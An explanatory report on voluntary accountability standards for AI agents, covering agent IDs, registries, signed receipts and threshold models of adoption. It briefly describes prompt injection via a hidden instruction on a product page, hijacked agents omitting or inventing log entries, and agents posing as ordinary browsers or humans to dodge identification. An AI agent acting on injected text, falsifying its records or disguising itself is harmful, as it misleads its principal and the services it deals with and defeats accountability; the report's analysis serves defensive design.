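# Voluntary accountability standards for AI agents: who must adopt them before they have force

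## What does an accountability standard ask of an AI agent, and who could adopt it?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on someone's behalf with little supervision, such as browsing websites, buying goods, sending messages or running code. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, and the company that builds it is its developer. Many developers also run their agents for users, which makes them deployers too. In July 2026, the network company Cloudflare reported that non-human traffic made up more than half of all internet traffic and that requests from AI agents had risen by over 1,700% (cited in Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu, 2026).

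An accountability standard is a published set of rules for ensuring that an agent's actions are recorded, can be traced to a responsible party, and can be responded to when they cause harm. No general law requires agents to meet one. Some laws, such as the EU's AI Act, require companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, but Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *IDs for AI Systems* that people can know this without knowing which system it is. For now, adoption of an accountability standard depends on the choices of companies and their customers.

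### A purchase that goes wrong

Suppose Ana asks a shopping agent to buy one refurbished laptop for under $600. She gives the agent her password for an online shop that has her card on file. The agent orders three laptops at $900 each that can't be returned, and Ana finds out from her bank.

The agent may have misread the listing. A seller may have hidden an instruction in the product page that the agent then obeyed (security researchers call this prompt injection). A thief with Ana's password may have sent a different agent to the shop. Or Ana may have ordered the three laptops herself, regretted it, and blamed the software. Who should bear the $2,700 loss depends on which of these happened.

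The shop sees a login with the right password, followed by an order. According to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), consumer businesses may struggle even to tell an agent from a human when the user has shared a password with it. The request may include a line of text naming the agent, but this proves little because any attacker can copy it. The shop can block Ana's account, but a malfunctioning agent can carry on at another shop that doesn't know about the problem.

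Ana has her original instruction and whatever the agent told her afterwards. She cannot show what was on the product page when the agent read it, or even that her agent placed the order. An investigator, who might work for the bank or the police, would start from the network address behind the order and ask an internet provider whose it was, possibly with a warrant. This can work. Investigators traced the agents that autonomously attacked the AI platform Hugging Face back to OpenAI, for example. Chan and colleagues, discussing a case similar to Ana's, concede that on a conservative view a proper ID would save investigators time but would not let them do anything new. Hadfield and colleagues are more worried about cases where tracing fails. Someone who deploys an agent and hides the evidence may leave the victim with nobody to pursue.

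Companies can have the same trouble with agents they run internally. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a procurement assistant that a team launches in a hurry, using an existing account with broad purchasing rights. Two weeks later the auditors find orders that breach policy, contracts renewed at outdated prices, and new bank details for some suppliers. Although the company owns every system involved, it needs a forensic investigation to work out what happened, because its evidence is a jumble of chat traces, pieces of prompts and tool logs.

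### Identifier, record, response

A standard that would have helped Ana has three parts. One is an agent identifier, a verifiable label that links the agent to its operator or principal, directly or through a registry. With an identifier, the shop would know that an agent placed the order, which agent it was, and where to send a complaint, but not whether Ana had authorised three laptops. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) stresses that the name of the software making a request reveals very little about whether anyone should grant it.

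To settle Ana's dispute, the record would have to show what she asked for, what authority the agent held, and what the agent then read and did. Kotz, in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, reports that two industry coalitions have asked for similar records in agentic commerce, with durable logs that separate what the human intended from what the agent executed. The developer will hold some of this record and the shop will hold some, and an investigator would need the identifier to match the two. The standard would set how long each must keep its part. Banks already keep their records for fixed periods, and a shop that deletes its logs after a week could do little to help a customer who opens her statement after a month.

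The last part is a route for response, which covers contact, blocking, shutdown and redress. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that gathers recommendations for its user across many services and then, without the user noticing, begins to spam discussion forums and overload websites. Each service can cut off its own connection to the agent, but that doesn't protect the others. If the agent shows the same ID everywhere, the services can all report it to the deployer. The deployer then sees several complaints about one agent, investigates, and can shut it down and tell the user. Chan and colleagues admit that a deployer might ignore the reports. A standard therefore has to require the responsible party to respond to reports as well as be findable, and if it is to help Ana get her money back, it needs a rule on who pays.

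### IDs for individual instances

The most detailed academic design for the identifier is still the one in *IDs for AI Systems*. Its main choice is to label each instance of an AI system as well as the system as a whole. An instance is, roughly, one chat session, with one user and one history of interaction. An instance's identifier is comparable to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that aircraft's maintenance history and to facts about every aircraft of the same model. Instances need separate identifiers because they can behave very differently. A million people may use the same shopping agent on the same day, and a hidden instruction on one product page may have hijacked only Ana's. User accounts and the access tokens that websites issue to software are too coarse to tell instances apart. An account only separates one user's activity from another's, while a token usually identifies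 a user or a device, and only to the service that issued it.

An ID in this design holds an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string whose first part is shared by all instances of the system and whose second part is specific to one instance. Attributes are any information about the instance, and the ID can contain them or link to them. They may concern its behaviour (earlier incidents), its properties (test results, or the system card in which a developer documents a system), its context (the instructions it is running under) or its relationships to other instances. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest three attributes for a first version: a system card, a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

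That last attribute matters because agents can start other agents. In another of the paper's scenarios, a user sets up an agent to run telephone scams, and the agent creates sub-agents, perhaps with several deployers, to make the calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID in its record of the call. When victims complain, the police can trace the sub-agents to the original agent, and then to the user. A user can easily break this chain by pasting the contents of one session into a new one, which has no link to the old, or by choosing a deployer that issues no IDs. The paper suggests that the telephone company could address the second problem by refusing to connect agents without IDs.

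Deployers would also need rules for when an instance counts as new. Starting a new chat creates a new ID. Reloading a saved session should keep the old one, since the session's history still helps to explain the instance's behaviour. If a user regenerates an answer and then continues from both versions, each branch gets its own ID with a link to their common ancestor. If a customer retrains a model on the customer's own data, the system half of the identifier has to change, because the retrained model may behave differently.

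None of this is worth much if IDs are easy to fake. Chan and colleagues describe three attacks and, for each, existing technology that could counter it:

| Attack | What happens at Ana's shop | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Someone alters the ID on its way to the shop | An encrypted connection of the kind that web browsers already use |
| ID spoofing | Someone invents an ID and passes it off as the developer's | A digital signature, which the shop checks against the developer's public key |
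| Instance spoofing | Someone attaches a genuine ID to a different agent | A cryptographic tie between the ID and the particular output, as in C2PA, a standard for proving where images and other content come from |

An ID that withstands all three is verifiable, but the shop still has to trust whoever wrote it, a question the paper sets aside. The contents may also be wrong through carelessness. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, so an ID linking to that card would have been genuine but out of date. A more serious danger is that people come to rely on IDs that attackers can forge. A criminal's agent could then pass for Ana's, and Ana might be unable to prove that the system had failed. Chan and colleagues therefore think that an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation.

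### A registry that holds the principal's name

An instance ID leads first to a deployer, whereas a design that came out of a workshop on 8 and 9 August 2026 leads to the principal. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University hosted the workshop for 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies, regulators and industry. Hadfield and colleagues published the design later that month.

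Linking an agent to its principal creates a privacy problem. Flanagan describes someone who asks an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If every website can link that agent to a named person and to everything else that person's agents have done, the websites together learn far more than they would from ordinary browsing.

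The workshop proposed pairwise pseudonymous identifiers. To get one, an agent must first register with a third party, the registry, and tie itself to a legal person, either a human being or a company. The shop sees only the identifier. Hadfield and colleagues compare it to a license plate, which means little to a passer-by but lets the right authority find the owner. In identity engineering generally, "pairwise" means that each counterparty receives a different identifier for the same party, so two shops cannot match up their customers by comparing identifiers.

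Giving each service a different ID for the same agent has a drawback that Hadfield and colleagues do not discuss. In the case of the malfunctioning agent, the deployer spotted the problem because many services reported the same ID. If the IDs differ, only the registry can tell that the complaints concern a single agent. The registry would then have to collect complaints and act on them, which is much more work than keeping a list of names.

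Alongside the identifier there is an agent profile, also held at the registry, which counterparties can query if the agent permits it. The contents would vary by industry, but the workshop expected some of them to become standard:

- a "bill of materials" for the agent, covering the AI models inside it, the evaluations they have been through, and the company that provides it
- the identity of the principal
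- the agent's authorization, meaning what it may do and who approved that
- further fields for particular settings, such as a short statement of what the agent is trying to achieve

Shops can choose whether to check an agent and how thoroughly. A shop selling a phone case might ignore identity. For a laptop, it might confirm that an identifier exists, and for three laptops on final sale, it might look up in the registry how much the agent was authorized to spend. That last check could have stopped Ana's order if someone had entered her $600 limit in the profile. A neutral party could hold more sensitive data in escrow and release it only through due legal process after an agent had caused harm.

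The workshop also wanted the scheme to handle agents that split, copy themselves or merge, and agents that might exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Hadfield and colleagues say the scheme needs no new legislation or public body, since existing and proposed protocols support most of its parts. They hope for a similar voluntary start for "model deployment cards", regular reports by developers on how their models behave in use. They may well be right about the technology, but if checks are optional, a shop that never checks gets no protection from the scheme, and an agent that never registers loses nothing at that shop.

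### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST, which cannot require private companies to follow its guidance, began work on agent identity in February 2026. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents, and asked for comments by 2 April. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

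The August post, which drew on those comments, recommends that an agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. It objects most strongly to giving an agent one's own password, as Ana did. A shared password destroys non-repudiation, the assurance that a party to a transaction cannot later deny having made it. The post also warns against long-lived access keys, which work for anyone who gets hold of them, and against permissions broader than the task. Asking the human to approve every step does not solve these problems, because people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading. In October, NIST published the second post in the series, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

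It is uncertain how much of this would apply to shopping agents. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, a law firm's summary of the February proposal, notes that the project does not aim to cover external agents from untrusted sources, though later stages may. An agent unknown to the shop it visits would fall into that category. NIST calls consumer settings the harder problem because the business has little or no control over how the agent identifies itself, and says efforts to issue agents with credentials tied to their users are at an early stage. It adds that secure methods will also have to be easy to use, or people will keep sharing passwords.

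The bodies that write internet standards have not settled some basic points either. Flanagan reports that two working groups at an Internet Engineering Task Force meeting in San Francisco discussed how imprecise existing protocols have been about whether an identifier names a piece of software or one running instance of it. Chan and colleagues' whole proposal depends on that distinction.

### Who could adopt, and who can press whom

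Developers, users and buyers, and service providers can each adopt an accountability standard in a different way. Developers adopt it by building agents that meet it. In the shopping case, the developer would issue the identifier, keep the log and answer the complaint. Users and buyers adopt it by insisting on agents that meet it. One shopper has little influence, but a company choosing an agent for 50,000 employees can write the requirement into the contract. Service providers, such as the operators of websites, payment networks and telephone services that agents use, adopt it by asking agents for an identifier and acting on the answer.

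Some people will run agents on their own computers, with no deployer to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues think these users would need a free, automated way to get one, because a standard could otherwise shut them out of services or force them to become a company's customers.

Chan and colleagues also ask why a deployer or user would present an ID when the parties who gain from seeing it are mostly on the other side of the transaction. They suggest that pressure from those parties could provide a reason. Governments could apply the most forceful pressure by ordering banks to collect IDs from any agent that moves a large sum. A voluntary standard can't rely on such an order, but a public agency can still press developers as a customer.

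Service providers also have a subtler option. They can offer agents a purpose-built connection, or plugin, that is faster and more reliable than clicking through a website, and require an ID to use it. But anyone can write a rival plugin that doesn't require an ID, as Chan and colleagues noted, so the provider may have to restrict the service itself, for instance by limiting how many requests an agent without an ID can make. The plugin may also become less attractive as agents improve. Agents still struggled with ordinary web pages in 2024, when the paper was written, but an agent that can easily use the normal checkout has less reason to use a plugin that requires an ID. For agents that do use the normal checkout, Chan and colleagues suggested testing whether a user is human and requiring an ID from any that fail. They expected this to work only for a while, because software was already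 getting better at passing such tests.

The remaining pressure comes from others who deal with agents. A large corporation could avoid agents that have no ID, which would push the agents' owners and developers towards getting one. For individuals, a software assistant might check the ID of each agent that contacts them and turn away the doubtful ones, much as a browser warns people before they open a website without a valid security certificate. Chan and colleagues admit that it remains unclear what information in an ID would justify turning an agent away.

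"IDs for AI Systems" recommends limited experiments in settings where an agent can do the most damage, mainly making large payments and contacting people, rather than a universal ID requirement. It says agents without IDs should still be able to use services. The risks of requiring IDs include tracking, pressure to attach ever more personal data, and unfair refusals of people whose agents resemble those of fraudsters.

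### From available to required

A voluntary standard gains force in stages. At first it is merely available. The rules are public and some agents conform, but agents that don't are treated the same as those that do. Ana's shop would take the order either way and probably not look. Later the standard may become expected. The shop now looks for an identifier and treats a missing one as a warning sign, and business customers ask developers why their agent has none, but the order still goes through. The standard has its full force when it becomes a condition of access, meaning that only conforming parties are served, or served on good terms. The shop then refuses the order or caps what an unidentified agent can spend. The limits on requests that Chan and colleagues suggest are a mild form of the same rule.

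The stages need not arrive everywhere at the same time. Hadfield and colleagues want identity requirements to rise with the stakes, just as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. A bank might refuse all unidentified agents while most shops still sell to them.

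## Why does each party wait for the others, and how many adopters end the wait?

Ana's shop would be safest if it refused every agent without an identifier. But while hardly any agents have one, that rule would mainly turn away paying customers. The developer of Ana's agent could start issuing identifiers now, but it would gain almost nothing while shops still accept orders without them. So shops and developers wait for each other, even if both would be better off with the standard in general use.

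*A research agenda for the study of social norm change* notes that moving early often puts people at a disadvantage, even when they share reasons to change. Parties can wait for two different reasons, and a remedy for one may not address the other.

### Coordination or free-riding?

In a coordination problem, each party would adopt if enough others did. Few people would pay for the only telephone in town, but most want one once their friends have one. Each party waits because it can't be sure the others will adopt. If developers and shops could all promise to adopt on the same day, with nobody bound unless enough of them signed, the problem would be solved, and nobody would have a reason to drop out later.

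In a free-riding problem, each party prefers that others bear the cost, however many have already adopted. Suppose the large shops check identifiers and report bad behaviour, and developers fix their agents as a result. A small shop that checks nothing still benefits from the better-behaved agents. It might sign a joint promise to check, but it would still have a reason to break it. To give the shop a lasting reason to check, someone has to keep rewarding that particular shop for checking or penalising it for not checking.

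One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a party would adopt the standard if everyone else already had. A developer would adopt it if shops handling most of the traffic refused agents without identifiers. It might not if those shops couldn't tell an unidentified agent from a human customer, because its agents could then use a well-policed web without the expense of adoption.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes voluntary research norms for AI laboratories. According to the paper, a lab that adopts them alone takes on disclosure, documentation and hostile checking of its results, and gets nothing back while its competitors abstain. The paper calls this a "classic coordination failure", which is right only if the lab would do the work once its competitors did. The lab might instead let them do it and use the time saved to get ahead, which would be free-riding.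 The paper proposes that publication venues demand the evidence, funders support independent checking, and regulators make compliance visible to buyers. These remedies would help in either case because they give each lab a reason of its own to comply.

Agents complicate adoption further because the party that does the work is often not the one that benefits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that the operators of the tools agents call would have to build the checks, while parties further up the chain benefit from accountability. It says the same split slowed the adoption of website certificates and email authentication.

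### Receipts that no service has a reason to sign

The protocol for signed receipts proposed in *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) shows how wide this gap between costs and benefits can be. It addresses a weakness in ordinary agent logs, where the software records its own misbehavior. A hijacked agent can omit or invent entries, and the company running it can edit them before the principal sees them. Under the protocol, each service that an agent calls would write a receipt of what it observed and sign it with its own key, which neither the agent nor its operator holds.

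In outline, Ana's agent would carry a signed authorization token containing her public encryption key. When the order arrived, the shop would check the token, accept or refuse the order, and write a receipt giving the type of action, the time, the result, and digital fingerprints of what the agent sent and received. The shop would encrypt the receipt so that only Ana could read it, then sign it and submit it to a public log that nobody could alter without leaving evidence. Ana could later retrieve every receipt that matched her token. If the agent falsely claimed to have ordered one laptop, the fingerprint on the shop's receipt would not match the claim.

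Figuera lists gaps in the scheme. An agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts, a service can collude with the agent's operator, and a log can return only ten of the twenty receipts it holds. But receipts take little computing to create. In tests on a laptop, each one took about 0.45 milliseconds of processor time and was smaller than half a kilobyte. A service that handles 1,000 calls a second would use a little under half of one processor core. These figures exclude the work of engineering the system and managing the signing keys. A shop's lawyers might also notice that the shop would be signing statements a customer could later use against it.

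Nearly all the benefit of a receipt goes to Ana. The shop already has its own logs, and a receipt that only she can decrypt adds nothing to them. Figuera acknowledges that services "wouldn't" issue receipts and that adoption in 2026 is zero.

Ana's shop would gain little from signing even if every other shop already did, so this is not a coordination problem. Ana would gain more, because she could compare receipts from several services and spot a false one, but none of that gain reaches the shop. No number of adopters will end the wait, so someone has to change what a service gets for signing.

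Figuera suggests three ways to do so, one of which is a legal mandate. The EU's AI Act already requires automatic logging for high-risk AI systems and obliges deployers to keep logs for six months, and the European Commission could specify a receipt format for these logs. But those duties concern AI systems and the companies that deploy them. A rule that bound Ana's shop would have to go further, and the standard would no longer be voluntary.

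Another option is to tie receipts to payment. Several companies are building systems through which agents pay, and such a system could pay only services that issue receipts. This looks the most promising of the three without a new law, because every shop wants to be paid. But the payment company would need its own reason to impose the rule.

The last is a trust premium, meaning that principals might prefer services that issue receipts and pay them more. Figuera expects this premium to develop slowly because people first have to learn why a receipt is worth paying for.

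*Authorization Architectures* makes two further suggestions. The law could place liability on whichever party failed to narrow an agent's permissions, which would give that party a direct reason to check them. Whoever runs the scheme could also make registration so easy that the approved route is the convenient one, since developers will otherwise go around it.

### Thresholds, expectations and two-sided markets

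Where the parties do have a coordination problem, enough adopters can end it. The classic treatment, Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), defines a person's threshold as the share of the group that must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of acting begin to exceed the costs for that person.

Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone. The next needs to see one rioter, the next two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, then the third, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would follow. An almost identical crowd would then produce one rioter instead of 100.

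Let F(r) be the share of people whose threshold is r or less. If a share r is acting now, a share F(r) will act in the next period, and the process stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25 out of 100. With a standard deviation below about 12.2, the riot stalls at around six people or fewer. Just above that figure, nearly everyone joins, even though the average threshold is still 25.

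A survey showing that most developers like an accountability standard is therefore weak evidence that they will adopt it. They may all be waiting for 30% of the industry to go first. It would be more useful to know whether any developers would adopt it alone, and whether there are enough of them to bring in the next group.

People in a crowd can react to what they see, but companies often have to commit money before they know what others will do. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) asked whether an industry can get stuck with an old standard when all its firms would prefer a new one. If every firm knows that the others prefer the new standard, they all switch, because each can foresee that the others will follow. If firms are unsure of one another's preferences, they can stay with the old standard, which Farrell and Saloner call excess inertia.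 A firm that is mildly in favour will join a bandwagon but won't start one, so if every firm is mildly in favour, none of them switches. Talking to each other solves this problem, though it can make inertia worse when firms' preferences conflict. This is a point in favour of industry workshops and public statements of intent, even non-binding ones.

Expectations are also central to Katz and Shapiro's *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), which studies products that become more valuable as more people use them. Economists call this a network effect. It can be direct, as with telephones, or indirect, as with computers, where buyers care how many others buy the same kind because more buyers attract more software. The effect between agents and services is mostly indirect. A developer has little direct use for other developers' identifiers, but the more agents have them,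 the more shops will find it worthwhile to check.

In Katz and Shapiro's model, consumers must buy before they know how large each network will be. When competing products don't work together, more than one outcome is possible, even if consumers' forecasts must prove correct. If consumers expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it does dominate. A widespread belief that a standard will succeed could similarly help it succeed. Katz and Shapiro also found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society. If shops already recognise and trust a developer's agents, that developer may see little point in a common identifier that gives newcomers the same standing.

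Some intermediaries need two groups of customers, each of which will join only if the other does. *Chicken & Egg* (Caillaud and Jullien, 2003) analysed competition between such intermediaries on the internet. One strategy in its model, called "divide and conquer", is to subsidise one group until it joins and recover the money from the other. An agent registry could give developers identifiers for free, or even pay them to register, and then charge shops for looking agents up. This requires an owner who can collect from the second group. An open standard that anyone can use for free has no such owner, so any subsidy has to come from somebody with another motive.

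### A worked example

An invented example shows how large the critical mass might be and what would change it. Let x be the share of agent traffic that conforms to the standard. Let y be the share of service traffic handled by services that check identifiers and treat conforming agents better. Counting traffic instead of companies gives a large shop more weight than a small one.

A developer's gain from conforming is y. If services with half the traffic reward conforming agents, the gain is 0.5. A service's gain from rewarding them is x, because checking is more useful when more agents have something to check. Costs, in the same units, are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 across the companies on each side. The developer with the lowest costs will conform once y passes 0.2, and the one with the highest will wait until y reaches 0.6. These costs work like Granovetter's thresholds, except that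 each company's decision depends on how many have adopted on the other side.

The share of agent traffic whose developers have costs below y is

x = (y − 0.2) / 0.4

and, by the same reasoning, the share of service traffic that rewards conforming is

y = (x − 0.2) / 0.4

with neither share able to fall below 0 or rise above 1.

The system can rest at three points. At x = y = 0, nobody gains anything by moving alone. At x = y = 1, everybody gains 1 and gives up at most 0.6, so nobody wants to leave. Setting x equal to y gives the third point, where 0.4x = x − 0.2 and so x = 1/3. This is the critical mass, from which the slightest push sends the system toward either no adoption or full adoption.

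Suppose a burst of enthusiasm gets some agents to conform, and each side then responds to the other in turn:

| Step | Start below critical mass | Start above critical mass |
|---|---|---|
| Agent traffic that conforms at first | 30% | 40% |
| Service traffic that then rewards it | 25% | 50% |
| Agent traffic that then conforms | 12.5% | 75% |
| Service traffic that then rewards it | 0% | 100% |
| Agent traffic that then conforms | 0% | 100% |

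Costs and gains are the same in both columns, but a difference of ten percentage points at the start leads to complete success in one and complete failure in the other. The failure leaves every company worse off than it could have been.

**Services that commit in advance.** Suppose no agents conform at first, but some services promise to reward conforming whatever happens. Assume that their costs are typical of services as a whole. Other services will follow only if x exceeds 0.2, the lowest cost among them. That happens when (y − 0.2)/0.4 exceeds 0.2, so y must exceed 0.28. If services with more than 28% of traffic commit, the rest follow and so do all the agents. If services with only 25% commit, 12.5% of agent traffic conforms, and no other services follow because that is below the 20% needed.

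The share of traffic needed also depends on which services commit. If they are the ones with the lowest costs, they must account for a third of the traffic rather than 28%, because they would have joined early anyway and the remaining services are harder to persuade. A promise from a reluctant service therefore helps more than one from a service that was already keen to join.

**Customer demand can end the wait.** Suppose no service commits, but users and business buyers want conforming agents enough to add 0.30 to every developer's gain. A quarter of agent traffic then conforms immediately. That brings in 12.5% of service traffic, which raises conforming agent traffic to 56%, then service traffic to 91%, and soon both reach 100%. The extra gain must exceed 0.28 for this to happen, the same figure as for committed services, because developers value rewards from services and customers equally.

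Customer demand must last until the rewards from services are enough to complete adoption, which happens after the second step, when 56% of agent traffic conforms. If customers lost interest after the first step, when a quarter conforms, adoption would fall back to zero.

So far we have assumed that an agent that doesn't conform gets none of the rewards. In practice, it can pose as a human customer, for example by logging in with its user's password. If services catch only half of the disguised agents, the other half get the good treatment anyway, and a developer's gain from conforming falls to y/2.

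This raises critical mass from x = 0.33 to x = 0.53. Services that commit in advance must now account for 56% of the traffic, twice as much as before. Even if every service rewards conforming, the gain is only 0.5, so developers with costs above that, who account for a quarter of agent traffic, never conform.

With slightly worse detection, the standard can't survive even if every service starts by rewarding agents that conform. If services catch 40% of disguised agents, half of agent traffic conforms at first, which is enough to keep services with only 75% of service traffic offering the reward. The conforming share of agent traffic then falls to 25%, the share of service traffic at services that reward it falls to 12.5%, and both eventually reach zero. In this example, the standard collapses if services catch fewer than 44% of disguised agents. Below that rate, recruiting more adopters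 only delays the collapse, and the effort would be better spent on detection.

Free-riding by services has a similar effect. If a service that never checks still gets half the benefit of other services' checks, its gain from checking is x/2. Services handling a quarter of service traffic would then never check, even if every agent conformed.

### What the example leaves out

The figure of 28% depends on the invented costs. Committed services would need only 14% of traffic if the costs ran from 0.1 to 0.5, but 42% if the costs ran from 0.3 to 0.7. Nobody has measured these costs for agent identifiers, so the example can't supply a target, but it can show which changes help and why adoption might stall.

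Real costs will not be spread evenly either. A few companies may carry much of the agent traffic, and one with more than a third of it could pass the example's critical mass alone. Costs could also have gaps like the one in Granovetter's second crowd. If the tenth of services with the lowest costs adopt, but the next group needs far more conforming agents than that tenth attracts, adoption stops there, however willing the companies after that group may be.

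The example also treats all traffic as one pool, but a bank gets little reassurance from identifiers on agents that browse recipe sites. Adoption is more likely to proceed separately in each industry, and luck may affect where it succeeds. Granovetter imagined random groups of 100 gathering in a large city whose inhabitants have the same even spread of thresholds as the first crowd. He calculated that more than half of the groups would produce no rioters or only one, because they happened to lack anyone with a threshold of 0 or anyone with a threshold of 1. By the same reasoning, a standard could catch on among airlines and fail among hotels without any deep difference between them. Researchers who simulated the adoption of secure internet routing could represent some of this structure because they knew roughly which networks were connected.

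The example keeps costs fixed, but a shop that refuses unidentified agents loses the most sales at the beginning, when most agents are unidentified, so getting adoption started is harder than the example suggests. Software suppliers would probably make adoption cheaper as it spread, which would make the later stages easier. The companies in the example also respond only to what has already happened. Expectations could lead some to adopt before it paid, or to ignore a promising start because they thought the standard would fail. The example also assumes that there is a single standard and that everyone who adopts it complies.

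### Committed minorities in the laboratory

The best-known experimental estimate of a critical mass is 25%, from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). The researchers recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs of players looked at a picture of a face, and each player typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their partner's choice and didn't know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name.

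The researchers then added confederates who always used the same new name, whatever their partners did. In five groups, confederates made up less than 25% of the population, and an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name by the end. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and at least 72% of the other players in each group adopted the new name. In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

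The result is good evidence that tipping points exist and can be sharp, but much weaker evidence of where the tipping point for an accountability standard would be. A new name for a face takes no effort to use and works as well as the old one. Once most partners use it, a player who refuses to switch loses money. A developer has to build and maintain something to adopt an accountability standard, and may do better by only pretending to adopt it. Players in the game could not free-ride or disguise themselves, and the confederates, who worked for the researchers, had nothing of their own to lose.

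Companies also make decisions differently from the players. In the model that Centola and colleagues fitted to their data, players choose the name that would have earned them the most over roughly their last dozen meetings. When a quarter of the group is committed, a few players will happen to meet several committed partners in quick succession, switch, and add to the pressure on everyone else. A developer is unlikely to redesign its agent because of one unusual week. The model predicts a higher critical mass for people with longer memories, though still well below half the group.

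Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal value, because the payments in the game strongly favoured coordination and people outside the laboratory may be attached to their established behaviour. When they added a bias towards the old convention to their model, the critical mass rose only slightly. But that bias represents a preference, not the cost of running identifiers and keeping records, which recurs for as long as a company takes part.

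The threshold varies even within the same kind of game. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had copies of a language model play it with one another, mostly in groups of 24, and repeated this with four models from 2023 and 2024. The minority needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which of two letters the group had started with. With one of the models, groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed minority. Companies, not their agents, will decide whether to adopt a standard, so these numbers don't transfer either, but they do show how far a threshold can move when players lean even slightly towards one option.

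An experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, comes closer to the position of a developer or a shop, because players faced a penalty for choosing differently from the others. Their preferences gradually shifted away from the established choice, and each player had to weigh the benefit of leaving it against the penalty. A threshold model correctly predicted whether the group would change in 96% of cases. Many groups stayed with a norm that had become bad for them, even when the players could set the penalty themselves, because they set it too high. The experimenters could calculate the threshold because they knew every payoff, but nobody yet knows the equivalent figures for the companies that would have to adopt an agent standard.

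## What can agent developers achieve by moving first?

With the invented costs used above, a developer with more than a third of all agent traffic could single-handedly set off the adoption of an accountability standard. Real costs are unknown, but the largest developers' share of agent traffic still matters because it determines whether one company's choice can change what shops do.

### Many agents, few models

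The most thorough survey of the field is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), which documents 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025, chosen from 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, act through tools and handle loosely worded tasks. It also needed a large public following or an important developer, such as a company worth at least $1 billion, and the public had to be able to use it for general tasks without programming.

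Twelve of the 30 agents are chat applications with tools, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude Code. Five are browser agents, such as Perplexity's Comet, and 13 are platforms on which businesses build agents for their own workflows. Seven researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent, and at least one other author reviewed every entry. They relied on public documents and what they could see in the products, and did not test the agents' behaviour. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four made substantive comments. A developer that does something useful without disclosing it therefore scores the same as one that does nothing.

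Companies incorporated in the United States develop 21 of the agents, and Chinese companies develop five. The underlying models come from fewer companies than the agents do. Apart from the Chinese developers, which run their own models, nearly all developers rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini.

This means three companies could write an accountability standard into the terms on which they supply their models, and so reach agent builders that would never adopt one on their own. But the calls a supplier sees an agent make to its model may reveal little about how the agent introduces itself to Ana's shop. Nine of the 30 agents also let customers choose among models from different companies, so a supplier that acted alone could lose business. It would be much safer for all three to act together.

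This evidence doesn't show how agent traffic divides among companies. The Index gives a product with millions of users the same weight as one with thousands, and traffic counts may include agents that pose as ordinary browsers in the human total. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each have more than one agent in the Index. Together they may well account for a large part of consumer agent traffic, but whether any one of them has a third of it is a guess.

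### What the 30 agents disclose

The Index covers all three parts of an accountability standard to some degree. These are the most relevant counts:

| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI | 21 |
| Publishes a stable name and network addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| Presents itself to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser | 6 |
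| Signs its requests cryptographically | 1 |
| Shows a detailed trace of its actions | 10 |
| Has a documented way for the user to pause or stop it | 20 |
| Has a program for reporting security flaws | 18 |
| Has a published safety evaluation of the agent, as well as of the model inside it | 4 |
| Has documented safety testing by a third party | 3 |

Identification is the weakest part. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, and the company's coding agent, Codex, did not. The figure makes the problem look slightly worse than it is, because many of the 13 business platforms mainly produce agents that work inside a company's own systems, where they don't have to identify themselves to unfamiliar websites. The chat and browser agents are the ones likely to visit Ana's shop.

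The results for records and response look better, but they mostly help the user. Ana might be able to read a trace of what her agent did, or stop it halfway through an order, but the shop can do neither. The reporting programs accept complaints from outsiders, but they are meant for security flaws, and an unwanted order of three laptops may not qualify.

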